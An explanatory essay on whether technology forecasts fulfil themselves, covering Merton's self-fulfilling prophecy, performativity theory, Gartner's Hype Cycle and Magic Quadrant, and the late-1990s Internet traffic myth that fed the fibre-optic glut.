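# Are consultancy forecasts of technology adoption self-fulfilling?

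## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A technology forecast is a published estimate of how fast a technology will spread, how much people will spend on it or how much it will be worth. Consultancies, banks and specialist research firms have issued such forecasts for the Internet, cloud computing, blockchain and artificial intelligence, and newspapers, company boards and ministries quote them widely. Suppose a research firm announces that businesses will spend $50 billion a year on warehouse robots within five years. A robot maker puts the figure on the first page of its pitch to investors and raises the money for a second factory. A retailer's board, worried that competitors will automate first, approves a trial. Five years later, spending is $48 billion a year, and the research firm cites its forecast as accurate. Nobody can tell from that total alone whether the firm read the market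 well or its forecast led to the factory, the trial and several hundred similar decisions.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He illustrated it with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin the bank and make the rumour true. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" which then makes the false idea come true. He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. In a footnote he set aside the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it coming true. For example, a warning of a grain shortage could lead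 farmers to plant more grain and so prevent the shortage.

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it, and a self-defeating forecast is one whose publication makes the predicted outcome less likely. The first definition is looser than Merton's, which requires the forecast to be false at the outset. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, finds that requirement troublesome because often there is no settled fact for the belief to contradict. He prefers "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have produced a different reality. The robot forecasts fit this wording, because there is no true figure for spending in five years' time while the buyers have yet to decide. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. That condition is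 too strict for forecasts, because an investor may know that a forecast is drawing money into robots and buy shares for that reason.

### Performativity

The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie came to the same subject through economics. They took the word "performativity" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had noticed that some sentences perform an act, as when someone makes a bet by saying "I bet you sixpence". Callon counted a discourse as performative if it "contributes to the construction of the reality that it describes". Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, points out that Callon also wrote, two pages later, that all science is performative. That cannot be true in the same sense, since astronomers' theories don't create planets. Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), in *The modes of performativity*, gathered 6,741 publications that use the word,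 in fields from gender studies to finance.

Here, performativity means the power of a statement, model or ranking to change the thing it describes, whether or not the change makes the statement true. In *Saving Austin From MacKenzie*, Maki objected to stretching Austin's term this far, because saying "I bet" *is* betting, whereas publishing a theory can at most cause something to change. His objection is fair as a point about vocabulary, and it is useful here because a forecast of robot sales can affect those sales only through the decisions of people who read it.

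MacKenzie distinguished three senses of performativity, each a special case of the one before. It is "generic" when people use a piece of economics at all, "effective" when that use has some effect on the economy, and "Barnesian" when the effect makes the economy more like the description. The last is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who in effect reversed Merton's parable. In his version, a prophecy that a new bank will open draws a few cautious deposits, the deposits make the bank safer, and its safety draws more.

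MacKenzie's main example was the Black–Scholes formula, which gives a price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a price fixed in advance. At first the formula matched prices on Chicago's options exchange badly. Traders began using it, some from sheets of prices that Fischer Black had computed, and for over a decade market prices matched it almost perfectly. The crash of 1987 made traders more alert to extreme events, and the fit worsened. Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie himself called it "crude" to think that any arbitrary formula could have come true with enough authority behind it. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) were more sceptical, and concluded that the research up to then did not support Callon's strong thesis that economists can make a theory true by construction.

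Management scholars disagreed in the *Academy of Management Review* about whether performativity is the same as self-fulfilment. Marti and Gond (2018), in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?*, proposed that people first try out a new theory, and the trials produce events that surprise everyone except those who hold it. These surprises then persuade the unconvinced to change how they work. Garud and Gehman (2019), in *Performativity*, accused them of "reducing performativity to self-fulfilling prophecies" and so ignoring what happens afterwards, when theories often lose their influence. D'Adderio, Glaser and Pollock (2018), in *Performing theories, transforming organizations*, added that a theory has no effect without the traders, price sheets and computers around it, and that its effects come by degrees and swing back and forth over time.

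Marti and Gond's reply, *How do theories become self-fulfilling?* (2019), accepted that a theory can stop being self-fulfilling, as Black–Scholes did after 1987. But it maintained that every theory people use is performative in the generic sense, which requires only use, while very few are performative in the Barnesian sense, in which use makes the theory more accurate. That distinction seems right, and their critics can accept it without weakening their own case. A forecast can move a great deal of money and still turn out badly wrong, so its influence and accuracy should be judged separately.

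### Who publishes forecasts, and of what

Publishers of technology forecasts tend to benefit from excitement about a new technology, though they earn their money in different ways. Industry analysts such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC sell research on technology markets to companies that buy or make technology and to their investors. Management consultancies give many of their forecasts away and charge clients for advice on the same technology. Banks and brokers publish "sell-side" research, which is written for investors whose trades or share issues the same bank may also handle. Pollock and Williams, in *The Business of Expectations*, call the analysts "promissory organisations". A former manager at Lancaster University, reviewing a later book of theirs for LSE, recalled hearing Gartner's suggestions in IT projects and taking some time to realise that Gartner was a private consultancy and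 not a colleague.

These firms forecast spending on a technology, the number of people or firms that will adopt it, and the value it will yield in profit or output. Readers easily confuse these three quantities.

Belief acts most directly on spending. If a thousand boards read that their rivals are about to buy robots and each raises its budget, spending rises before any robot is in use. Adoption also requires people to keep using the robots. Biggs describes an experiment by Salganik and Watts, who let visitors to a website download songs and see how often others had downloaded them. Partway through, the researchers inverted the download counts. The least popular songs gained listeners and the favourites lost them, but over time the best songs climbed back. Listeners' choices depended a good deal on what they believed was popular, but also on the songs themselves.

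Belief alone cannot create value. Biggs uses Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston as a natural experiment, because there was nothing behind it except belief. Ponzi promised investors a 50 per cent return in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, but he never attempted the trade. In 1920 the amount invested quadrupled every month, and about twenty thousand people invested in July alone. Ponzi paid early investors their returns out of later investors' deposits, so the belief that the scheme paid was true for some months, even though the scheme never produced anything. It collapsed after a newspaper discovered that Ponzi had once been arrested for fraud.

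Placebos come closest to showing that belief alone can produce a result, since patients who wrongly believe they have had morphine feel less pain. Believing that a warehouse robot works does not improve its performance. Belief in robots can attract money to pay for engineers and factories, which Ponzi's scheme never funded, but the engineers still have to make the robots work.

### How belief can help a technology, and how it can backfire

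There are three main ways in which belief can improve the odds that a technology succeeds.

A forecast may lead users to adopt the same standard. A firm choosing between two incompatible robot control systems cares which one will still have spare parts and trained technicians in ten years. If a well-known analyst predicts that one system will take 70 per cent of the market, that alone is a reason to choose it, and the prediction can come true even if the other system is better. In *The consequences of our expectations*, Carrigan (2019) summarises the sociologist Jens Beckert's argument in *Imagined Futures* that expectations coordinate people by giving them a common focus.

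A forecast can help cause the adoption it predicts if it brings orders forward and costs fall as makers build more. Suppose the cost of a robot drops by a fifth each time makers double the total number they have ever built. If a forecast brings forward enough orders to raise this number from 1,000 to 8,000, the total doubles three times, and the cost of a robot falls from $100,000 to about $51,000. Buyers who could not justify the first price may find the second attractive.

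A forecast may also lead suppliers to build what users need. A robot is not much use without grippers, software and somebody to repair it, and few firms will provide these for customers who do not yet exist. A forecast of a large market gives them a reason to start. Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations keep investors funding many ventures before anyone has shown their practical value. They add that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of whole industries.

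That damage is one effect of overbuilding. If five robot makers all trust the $50 billion figure and each builds enough capacity to serve a third of it, together they can serve about $83 billion of demand. Prices then fall, some makers go bankrupt, and lenders turn away later projects that would have been profitable. Customers meanwhile get cheap robots, so the number in use may beat the forecast while spending and profits fall short of it, and whether the forecast came true depends on which of these it predicted.

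A forecast of falling prices can also delay the fall by leading buyers to wait. For example, a retailer can buy a robot today for $100,000 that saves $30,000 a year, but reads that next year's model will cost $60,000. Waiting a year gives up $30,000 in savings and cuts $40,000 from the price, so the retailer waits. If most buyers do the same, makers don't sell enough robots to bring the cost down as expected, and the cheaper model arrives late or not at all. A forecaster who knew how strongly buyers would react could in principle publish a figure that stays right after the reaction, but few forecasters know this.

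### When belief takes hold

Biggs gives several reasons why people act on a belief that the evidence does not yet support. They may defer to an expert. They may risk much more by ignoring the belief than by acting on it, like the depositor, for whom withdrawing savings is a small nuisance but leaving them in a failing bank means losing everything. Somebody may also gain by spreading the belief. All three reasons apply to technology forecasts. The forecaster has a reputation, a trial of a few robots looks cheap beside the prospect of falling behind, and robot makers can choose the highest published figure for their pitch.

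This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Biggs imagines several homeopaths selling useless remedies. Those who sincerely believe in the remedies get the best results, because their enthusiasm strengthens the placebo effect, and over time they drive out their cautious colleagues. Customers could select forecasters who believe in their own forecasts in much the same way.

Marti and Gond describe conditions under which belief in a theory reshapes practice. It helps if the theory has powerful early backers and is built into tools that people use at work. Its effects must be visible, and other people must not act in ways that cancel them. It also helps if people are unhappy with the way things are, and if those already convinced can explain surprising results to the rest. Technology forecasts often have powerful backers, but their effects are harder to see, since a company may need years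 to learn whether its robots paid for themselves.

### Four questions to put to a forecast

To judge whether a particular forecast fulfilled itself, an investigator has to answer four questions:

1. Did decision-makers use the forecast?
2. Did it change their spending or policy?
3. Did that change bring the outcome nearer to the forecast?
4. Would the outcome have come anyway?

The first three questions follow MacKenzie's generic, effective and Barnesian senses. Many forecasts meet only the first, because people use them but their use has no effect. Marti and Gond describe managers who have already settled on a strategy and then look for a theory to justify it. A forecast quoted in a minister's speech may likewise have only justified a decision already made.

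The last question is what would have happened had nobody published the forecast, and it is the hardest to answer. Biggs compares two sequences. In one, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well because of the teaching. In the other, the pupil is gifted, the teacher notices, and the pupil does well because of the gift. In both cases an observer sees a belief, some behaviour and a result that matches the belief. The two differ only in what would have happened if the teacher had believed something else. Merton saw how this misleads people, since the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof".

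Researchers can test whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' results. They tell a teacher that certain pupils, actually picked at random, show special promise, and compare results at the end of the year. One analysis pooled experiments of this kind that used IQ tests. It found that under the most favourable conditions, 63 per cent of the pupils said to be promising scored above the median of the rest, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the belief had no effect. So belief has an effect, though a modest one. Outside the experiments, however, teachers' expectations mostly agree with pupils' earlier test scores, so much of the match between expectation and result comes from teachers judging correctly.

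The evidence only partly supports Merton's own famous example. Runs did force American banks to suspend withdrawals, including some that seem to have been sound, but according to Biggs there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. Studies of bank failures in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based his parable, found that the banks that failed already differed financially from the survivors. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about the books, kept their money in. So in many of the failures, the rumour of insolvency was probably correct.

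## How Gartner's charts shape technology markets

Outsiders have studied Gartner's inner workings more closely than those of any other technology forecaster. Gideon Gartner founded the firm in 1979, and its analysts advise companies on which technology to buy, from whom and when. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, have followed Gartner and its rivals for well over a decade. Much of their work concerns two Gartner charts. The Hype Cycle places technologies on a curve of rising and falling expectations, and the Magic Quadrant compares vendors within one market. Neither chart includes a spending total. If the charts shape markets, they do so by changing what firms buy and when, which may or may not raise their overall spending.

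### The Hype Cycle

Jackie Fenn drew the first Hype Cycle in 1995, in her first year as a Gartner analyst. Time runs along the bottom and expectations up the side. A technology starts at the "Innovation Trigger", when an event attracts attention, and climbs to the "Peak of Inflated Expectations". When products disappoint, the technology drops into the "Trough of Disillusionment". It climbs the "Slope of Enlightenment" as the firms that persist learn what it is good for, and ends on the "Plateau of Productivity", where most people recognise its benefits. The line joins a bell curve of enthusiasm to an S-curve of performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The chart therefore shows excitement on the left and how well the technology works on the right, using the same vertical axis for both.

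*After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) describes how analysts decide where to place each technology on a chart. Each dot has an analyst responsible for it, who draws on financial forecasts, vendors' briefings, clients' questions and Google Trends. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 colleagues argue over a typical chart. Another called the final position a "judgment call".

Gartner's hype cycle chart began as a warning to buyers. According to the book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, it later became a guide to timing. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) already promised to help clients decide when to adopt. Gartner asks clients whether they are "Type A" (aggressive), "Type B" (moderate) or "Type C" (conservative). When software rented over the Internet was new, one analyst would tell cautious clients to wait, but say that a Type A firm could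 start as the technology slid into the "trough of disillusionment".

Some clients have based large investments on the chart. One analyst described big American banks that spent their innovation budgets according to Hype Cycles for their industry. Another recalled clients who bought a technology early because Gartner had expected it to mature quickly, but it languished and they could not use it.

### From a briefing to a shortlist

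Pollock and Williams report in *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* that Gartner's staff traced the first use of the Magic Quadrant to a conference in 1986. The chart shows vendors as dots in a square divided into four boxes. A higher dot means a greater "ability to execute", roughly whether the vendor delivers what it sells, and a dot further to the right means a more complete "vision" of where the market is going. The best-placed vendors are in the top right-hand box, "Leaders". The other boxes are "Challengers", "Visionaries" and "Niche Players".

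Buyers had mostly compared products on functions and cost. A senior Gartner analyst told a conference that this no longer worked, because rival products did much the same things and a buyer would depend on its vendor for years. He said a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of the criteria. Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner thereby gave buyers a new way to judge vendors, and gave vendors a new way to describe themselves.

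Suppose a small company sells software that draws up hospital rotas. Its founder asks Gartner for a briefing, a meeting in which a vendor explains its product to an analyst, and repeats the pitch that won over investors. Pollock and colleagues quote an adviser to entrepreneurs who says that first briefings typically break down in under 30 minutes. If the next one goes better, the analyst has to decide which market the software belongs to, because a product that fits none of Gartner's categories won't appear on any of its charts.

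When the analyst starts work on the relevant chart, the company fills in a questionnaire. One vendor's answers ran to about 50 pages. The analyst also talks to hospitals that use the software, and scores the company from one to three on each measure in a published list. Colleagues then review the draft. A senior analyst told Pollock and Williams that a piece took him 42 days to publish, and that as many as 17 people might comment on a controversial one.

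The chart normally has room for 20 to 25 vendors, though hundreds may compete in the market. If the rota company gets a place, it can pay several thousand pounds for reprints to show to hospitals. A hospital's IT manager cannot examine every product, and may invite only vendors on the chart to bid. In *Selling Your Vision*, an analyst at Forrester, a rival of Gartner, writes that clients usually want "a very short list of vendors". *Managing the Metrics*, another chapter of *After Hype*, cites trade literature in which buyers commonly draw their whole shortlist from the Magic Quadrant. According to one popular guide, a place among the Leaders almost guarantees a spot on the shortlist. The guide is for vendors who want to climb the chart, so its author had some reason to stress the rewards.

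### What the researchers saw

In *Appendix Research Design and Methods*, Pollock reports more than 140 interviews between 2009 and 2024, including over 26 with current or former Gartner analysts, 35 with start-ups, and 64 with specialists in "analyst relations", whom vendors employ to deal with firms like Gartner. The team also spent about 800 hours at these specialists' events and four weeks inside one of their agencies, where they watched ten live briefings. Pollock won a seat on the board of the specialists' professional body, which gave him unusual access, but his informants make their living from the belief that the charts matter. He gives no separate count of interviews with buyers, so the two cases in which the researchers watched a buyer at work are especially important.

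In the first, Pollock and Williams spent almost a year observing an English council choose a system for managing its dealings with customers. The favourite was a young company that they call NewVendor. Nobody at the council had heard of it, so the IT manager rang Gartner for a rating. The analyst and two American colleagues had not heard of it either, and Gartner advised that choosing it was not necessarily in the council's best interests. NewVendor protested that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the earlier answer. Shortly afterwards the council dropped NewVendor anyway. Some staff already had doubts about an unknown supplier, so Gartner's first answer may only have tipped the balance. But it gave the doubters their best argument, even though Gartner had based it on having no record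 of the company and had not assessed its software.

In the other case, an IT manager whom Pollock and Williams call Sergio gave them access to a year of his emails. His organisation was installing a system from "SoftCo", a vendor that Gartner had marked down for its ability to execute. Sergio wanted SoftCo to keep investing in his sector, so he built a relationship with the Gartner analyst and let SoftCo know that Gartner was watching his project. SoftCo sent highly competent staff to finish it on time.

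Then Sergio's own team found serious faults and asked for a delay. He resisted, because a delay would have confirmed Gartner's low opinion of SoftCo. He eventually had to postpone, then launched with many problems unsolved and had to shut the system down for several days. He told the analyst that the project was going really well. In the next Magic Quadrant, SoftCo had moved up slightly but had not overtaken anyone.

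In MacKenzie's terms for economic models, the chart had an effect here but did not become more accurate as a result. Because of it, SoftCo spent more on one customer, and that customer rushed the work and hid the result from the person rating SoftCo. Pollock and Williams also found that buyers joked about the chart's flaws but still used it. A manager who doubts a ranking may act on it anyway if they expect other people to.

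Vendors have since become more methodical. The specialists in *Managing the Metrics* advise approaching analysts in the "off-season", just after a chart comes out, when the criteria for the next one are still open. Some feed analysts damaging information about competitors. One specialist's employer led the chart for one product but trailed badly in the chart for another. He persuaded the analyst that customers now wanted both products together, and in 2016 the ranking firm replaced the two charts with one, which his employer led for three years. His employer's standing rose because the market had been redefined. In earlier work on the Magic Quadrant, Pollock and Luciana D'Adderio likewise found that its layout and categories help determine which vendors compete with each other.

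The charts also affect decisions inside vendors. Some large companies judge divisions by their positions in rankings, and specialists said that a company might retire a product after its ranking disappeared.

*After Hype* argues from these practices that hype has become "a business in its own right". It describes hype as once a mass of unchecked promises, much of which analysts and their counterparts at vendors have "tamed" into charts, briefings and categories since the dotcom crash. It has good evidence that a profession has grown up around managing expectations, but less evidence on whether buyers now decide differently. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* concedes that the extent of that change "remains to be demonstrated empirically".

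### Who pays Gartner

Gartner earns its money largely from subscriptions, which give clients its research and conversations with its analysts. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, with Gartner the clear leader. The head of IT at the charity Parkinson's UK told the trade publication Tech Monitor about paying £10,000 or £12,000 for reports and perhaps access to a person. Pollock and Williams cite spending of up to £1 million a year on such research at larger firms.

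Vendors also buy Gartner's research and reprints of charts on which they do well, so critics complain that Gartner takes money from companies it rates. In *Why You Should Engage With Analysts*, a guide from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, King and D'Amico (2025) say that many founders dismiss the whole business as "pay-to-play", but that this is a mistake because analysts can determine whether a sale to a large company succeeds.

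Gartner replies that analysts around the world review each piece of research, that managers must approve it, and that it follows published criteria and a code of ethics. These checks can catch a careless or prejudiced analyst, but they are weaker against a bias that serves the whole firm, since the reviewers work for it too. However, the complaints that Pollock and Williams heard in the field were about an analyst's conduct. SoftCo's staff called its analyst vain and unwilling to listen to facts, and a well-informed customer said that the analyst had never contacted him, but nobody said that a rival had bought its position. A fair test would compare how Gartner places vendors that pay it a great deal with how it places vendors that pay it little, among companies whose customers are equally satisfied. That would require figures from Gartner's accounts.

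### A mirror or a maker of markets?

Fenn says the Hype Cycle is "a mirror held up to reality". Booms and busts in tulips and railways happened long before anyone drew the curve. Pollock and Williams reply that the chart helps make the market, because vendors and buyers adjust their plans to it. Gartner's analysts seem to agree, and one said the point was no longer controversial among colleagues.

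A Gartner chart could place a technology correctly and still lead companies to buy it sooner. To test whether the chart itself affects purchases, researchers would need a case in which a technology's position changed for a reason unrelated to its progress.

Gartner's changes to its charts can help show whether the charts influence sales. Analysts found that certain "perennial favourites" had stayed on one chart for years, so they now remove a technology after at most three to make room for others. If two technologies are selling equally well and only one reaches that limit, a later drop in its orders relative to the other would show that buyers were responding to the chart. Orders may also have fallen when analysts abruptly dropped "Big Data" from the Hype Cycle. People in that industry were "mortified" and commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled, but these reactions don't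 show that orders fell. For the Magic Quadrant, a researcher could compare vendors just inside the Leaders box with vendors just outside it. Their scores hardly differ, so a jump in sales at the line would be due to the label.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

Gerard, a critic of the blockchain industry, objects that no empirical study underlies the Hype Cycle. He points to an earlier version by a writer named Fosdick, who admitted he had not quantified his observation. Gerard adds that promoters of failed technologies like the curve because it shows recovery as inevitable.

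Gartner's published charts cannot settle whether its forecasts are self-fulfilling, because analysts place each technology on a line that is already drawn. A technology that never recovers stays in the trough or drops off the chart, and the shape of the line stays the same. Analysts also have a rule against moving a technology backwards, and one said this would amount to admitting a mistake. They broke the rule in 2024 by moving Edge AI (AI that runs on local devices) and cloud AI services back from their 2023 positions. The smartphone, one of the most successful products of the period, never appeared on the chart at the right time, and Gartner now uses the omission to train new analysts.

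A real test would have to include technologies that failed and measure expectations separately from use, for example by counting press articles and paying customers. Fenn's favourite confirmation is that a colleague used the chart in 1999 to predict the dotcom crash, but one correct prediction cannot show that the five stages are typical.

Analysts' numerical forecasts also have a patchy record. In 2011 IDC forecast that phones running Microsoft's Windows Phone would outsell iPhones within five years. At the end of 2016 Microsoft's share was below 1 per cent. Early in 2009 Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC sales in history, but later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Tech Monitor picked these examples because they were misses, so they don't show how often forecasts are wrong. Forrester says that it reviews the accuracy of its predictions every year.

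Bad forecasts do not seem to harm analysts much. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst go through his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 per cent of campuses by 2001. About ten years after that prediction, few in the room thought it had come true, and the audience laughed along with him.

Pollock and Williams concluded that Gartner's products differ greatly in their influence. Its market definitions last and exclude vendors that do not fit them. Its rankings have a strong effect, though people dispute them. Its bold predictions attract attention for a while and then fade. Pollock and Williams are therefore wary of the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which suggests that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it.

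### Shortlists, timing and the size of the market

There is good evidence that Gartner affects which vendors get onto a shortlist. The council's decision shows this directly, and vendors would have little reason to put money and effort into rankings otherwise. A ranking could also be self-fulfilling if a Leader wins more contracts, uses the income to improve its product and so deserves its place the following year. The fieldwork makes that plausible, but it does not follow vendors' sales closely enough to prove it.

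The evidence on timing is weaker. It is mainly analysts' recollections of clients such as the banks, and the analysts have an interest in seeming influential. The heads of IT who spoke to Tech Monitor said they put little weight on predictions when setting strategy, though one acknowledged that a report might occasionally strengthen the case for a project.

Neither kind of influence necessarily makes the market larger. The council still needed a system after it dropped NewVendor, so a rival stood to gain the sale. SoftCo's extra staff went to a customer that had already bought its software. The Hype Cycle could raise spending in a given year if it led firms to buy sooner, and early orders can lower costs and attract later buyers, but nobody has traced that sequence from a Gartner chart. Gartner has also forecast totals, such as the value of online trade between businesses and of blockchain.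 It can keep a vendor off a shortlist, but it may have no power to make those totals come true.

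## Internet traffic forecasts and the fibre glut, 1997 to 2002

In the late 1990s, a single statistic about Internet traffic influenced far more spending than Gartner's charts, which mostly affect which vendor gets an order. The US government said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Companies deciding whether to lay cables across continents used this figure as a forecast, although it described the recent past. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but growth had slowed to roughly one doubling a year by the time most of these companies heard the figure.

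### Where the figure came from

The best-known version of the claim about traffic growth appeared in April 1998, when Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Department of Commerce report, that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days". A few pages later they attributed the estimate to UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET ran one of the largest backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks.

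Margherio and colleagues' endnotes cite a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which used data from UUNET, as the source for both sentences. Inktomi was making the economic case for caching (storing copies of popular web pages near their readers to save network capacity), so rapid traffic growth supported its argument. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, mistakenly gives the source of the figure as a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power.

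The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, kept a copy of the white paper. In *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that Inktomi credited the claim to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) noted that Inktomi's data went no later than the end of 1996, so the government was describing 1998 with figures from an exceptional period that had already ended. WorldCom had also spread the claim. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites a trade association report that traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997.

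Odlyzko found that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business, were usually describing the capacity of UUNET's own network rather than the traffic it carried. That capacity did grow about sevenfold in the year to mid-1998, as the company added routes and faster lines. At a conference in May 1998 the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. A former UUNET engineer later defended O'Dell by saying he had described one company's network, not the whole Internet. That defence does not cover UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, who said in September 2000 that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

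Once the Commerce Department had published the figure, journalists could attribute it to the government. The Associated Press opened its story with the figure, and *Internet Info for Real People*, a newspaper column (Curt, 1998), described how quotations from the report "ricocheted" through the media. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. ClickZ, a trade publication, found the figure in share prospectuses, investor presentations and industry analysts' reports.

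Carrier executives also used the claim that traffic was doubling every three or four months to raise expectations of profit. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, describes a meeting in 2000 at which James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, discussed his results with financial analysts and cited this growth rate as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years.

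### What traffic was doing

A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and about 312,000-fold in five years. That is almost 10,000 times the growth of a quantity that doubles once a year, which grows 32-fold in five years.

Anyone could have checked the faster rate against what people were doing online. *Internet growth myths*, a 2001 set of slides by Odlyzko, starts from the last complete measurement of traffic. The US National Science Foundation paid for the backbone until the end of 1994, when the backbone carried about 15 terabytes (15 trillion bytes) a month. If traffic had doubled every three months from then to the end of 2000, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month. Each of the 150 million American users would have received 5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users then had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second, and they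 were online for less than an hour a day.

Measuring the real rate was harder, because the companies that took over the backbone did not publish their traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated monthly traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways. About 20 million home accounts, connected for 25 hours a month at a typical 5,000 bits per second, would produce 1,000 terabytes. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total should be at least 2,000. The public exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, carried 1,200 terabytes, which they guessed was 30 per cent of the total, giving 4,000. The carrier MCI had published its own traffic, and its probable market share implied a total of between 2,500 and 3,700.

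The table below compares Odlyzko's estimates, from *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), with the traffic that doubling every 100 days would have produced from the same starting point.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
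| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 468 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 5.9 billion |

Odlyzko's estimates are rough, and by "doubling each year" he means anything between 70 and 150 per cent growth. The consultancy RHK put growth at about 200 per cent a year, and J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, relying partly on Odlyzko's work, put it close to 100 per cent. The research firms Probe Research and Ovum had earlier published estimates near a doubling a year. Some consultancies and industry analysts therefore had the right order of magnitude during the boom, but their numbers did not displace the more exciting one.

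### Why the engineers kept quiet

In August 2010 Odlyzko asked the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list what its members had believed at the time. Many replied, some privately and some in long telephone calls. They were volunteers recalling events from a decade earlier, and at least one shared memory looks wrong. Several were sure that O'Dell had said "nine months", and one reported that O'Dell remembered it that way too, but Odlyzko could find no document to support this.

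People who had entered the industry late, or had worked for small providers, tended to believe the claim because their own companies were growing very fast. One had increased its traffic a thousandfold in two years. Veterans of the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see how much data UUNET exchanged with their networks, and they heard from salespeople which customers it was winning and from suppliers how much equipment it was buying. They told Odlyzko that they had rolled their eyes at UUNET's figures but had not contradicted them in public.

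They gave several reasons. The veterans were a small group and did not like to criticise one of their own in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, another large backbone company, thought that if they said traffic was growing more slowly, people would suspect that Genuity was losing customers. The claim also made it easier for engineers to get money for new equipment, if the finance director believed the Internet was growing very fast.

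At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's Internet business called Odlyzko to a meeting. They had been telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year, and some customers had noticed that AT&T's own researchers said it only doubled. Odlyzko persuaded the managers that the researchers were right. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, yet many in the room seemed disappointed. They had believed in the faster growth, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get resources from the rest of the company.

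He concluded that few people were lying, but that many had a reason to leave their superiors with the wrong idea. IT managers similarly joked about the Magic Quadrant but kept using it. A forecast can therefore keep its influence long after the people best placed to judge it have stopped believing it.

### The building boom

Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*) that belief in rapid internet traffic growth led more than a dozen companies to build networks. Companies around the world spent $35 billion on communications networks and laid 100 million miles of optical fibre in the two years to June 2001, according to Deseret News (*Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*).

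Odlyzko blames the glut on builders who believed the wrong growth rate for the Internet and applied it to the whole network, of which the Internet was still a small part. At the end of 1997 voice calls took up about 45 per cent of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks and were growing 10 per cent a year. Companies' private data lines took up another 45 per cent and were growing 40 per cent a year. Only the remaining 10 per cent, the public Internet, was doubling annually. At these rates, 100 units of total demand would have grown to about 400 in four years, with voice rising from 45 to 66, private lines from 45 to 173 and the Internet from 10 to 160. If the Internet had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have risen almost 2,500-fold.

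Over those four years companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States fivefold. Engineers also found ways to send about 100 times as much data down each strand, mainly by using many colours of light at once, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold. That was 125 times as much growth as in demand, but anyone who believed the 100-day figure would have thought it only a fifth of what the country needed. Traffic had to double seven times to catch up, which would take less than two years at one doubling every 100 days but seven years at one doubling a year, longer than carriers that had borrowed to build could wait.

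How much of this was waste was disputed. Fibre carries nothing until its owner attaches lasers and receivers, which the industry calls lighting it. In March 2001 the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 3 per cent of available American capacity carried traffic. According to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), critics then used this figure against the industry analysts who had failed to question the demand forecasts. The carrier Qwest objected to the word "glut". According to Shread's *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (2001), Qwest said that lighting fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it, so owners would do so only when it was profitable. Qwest had a point, because the unlit share exaggerates the waste when a company that has paid to dig a trench will sensibly put in spare strands.

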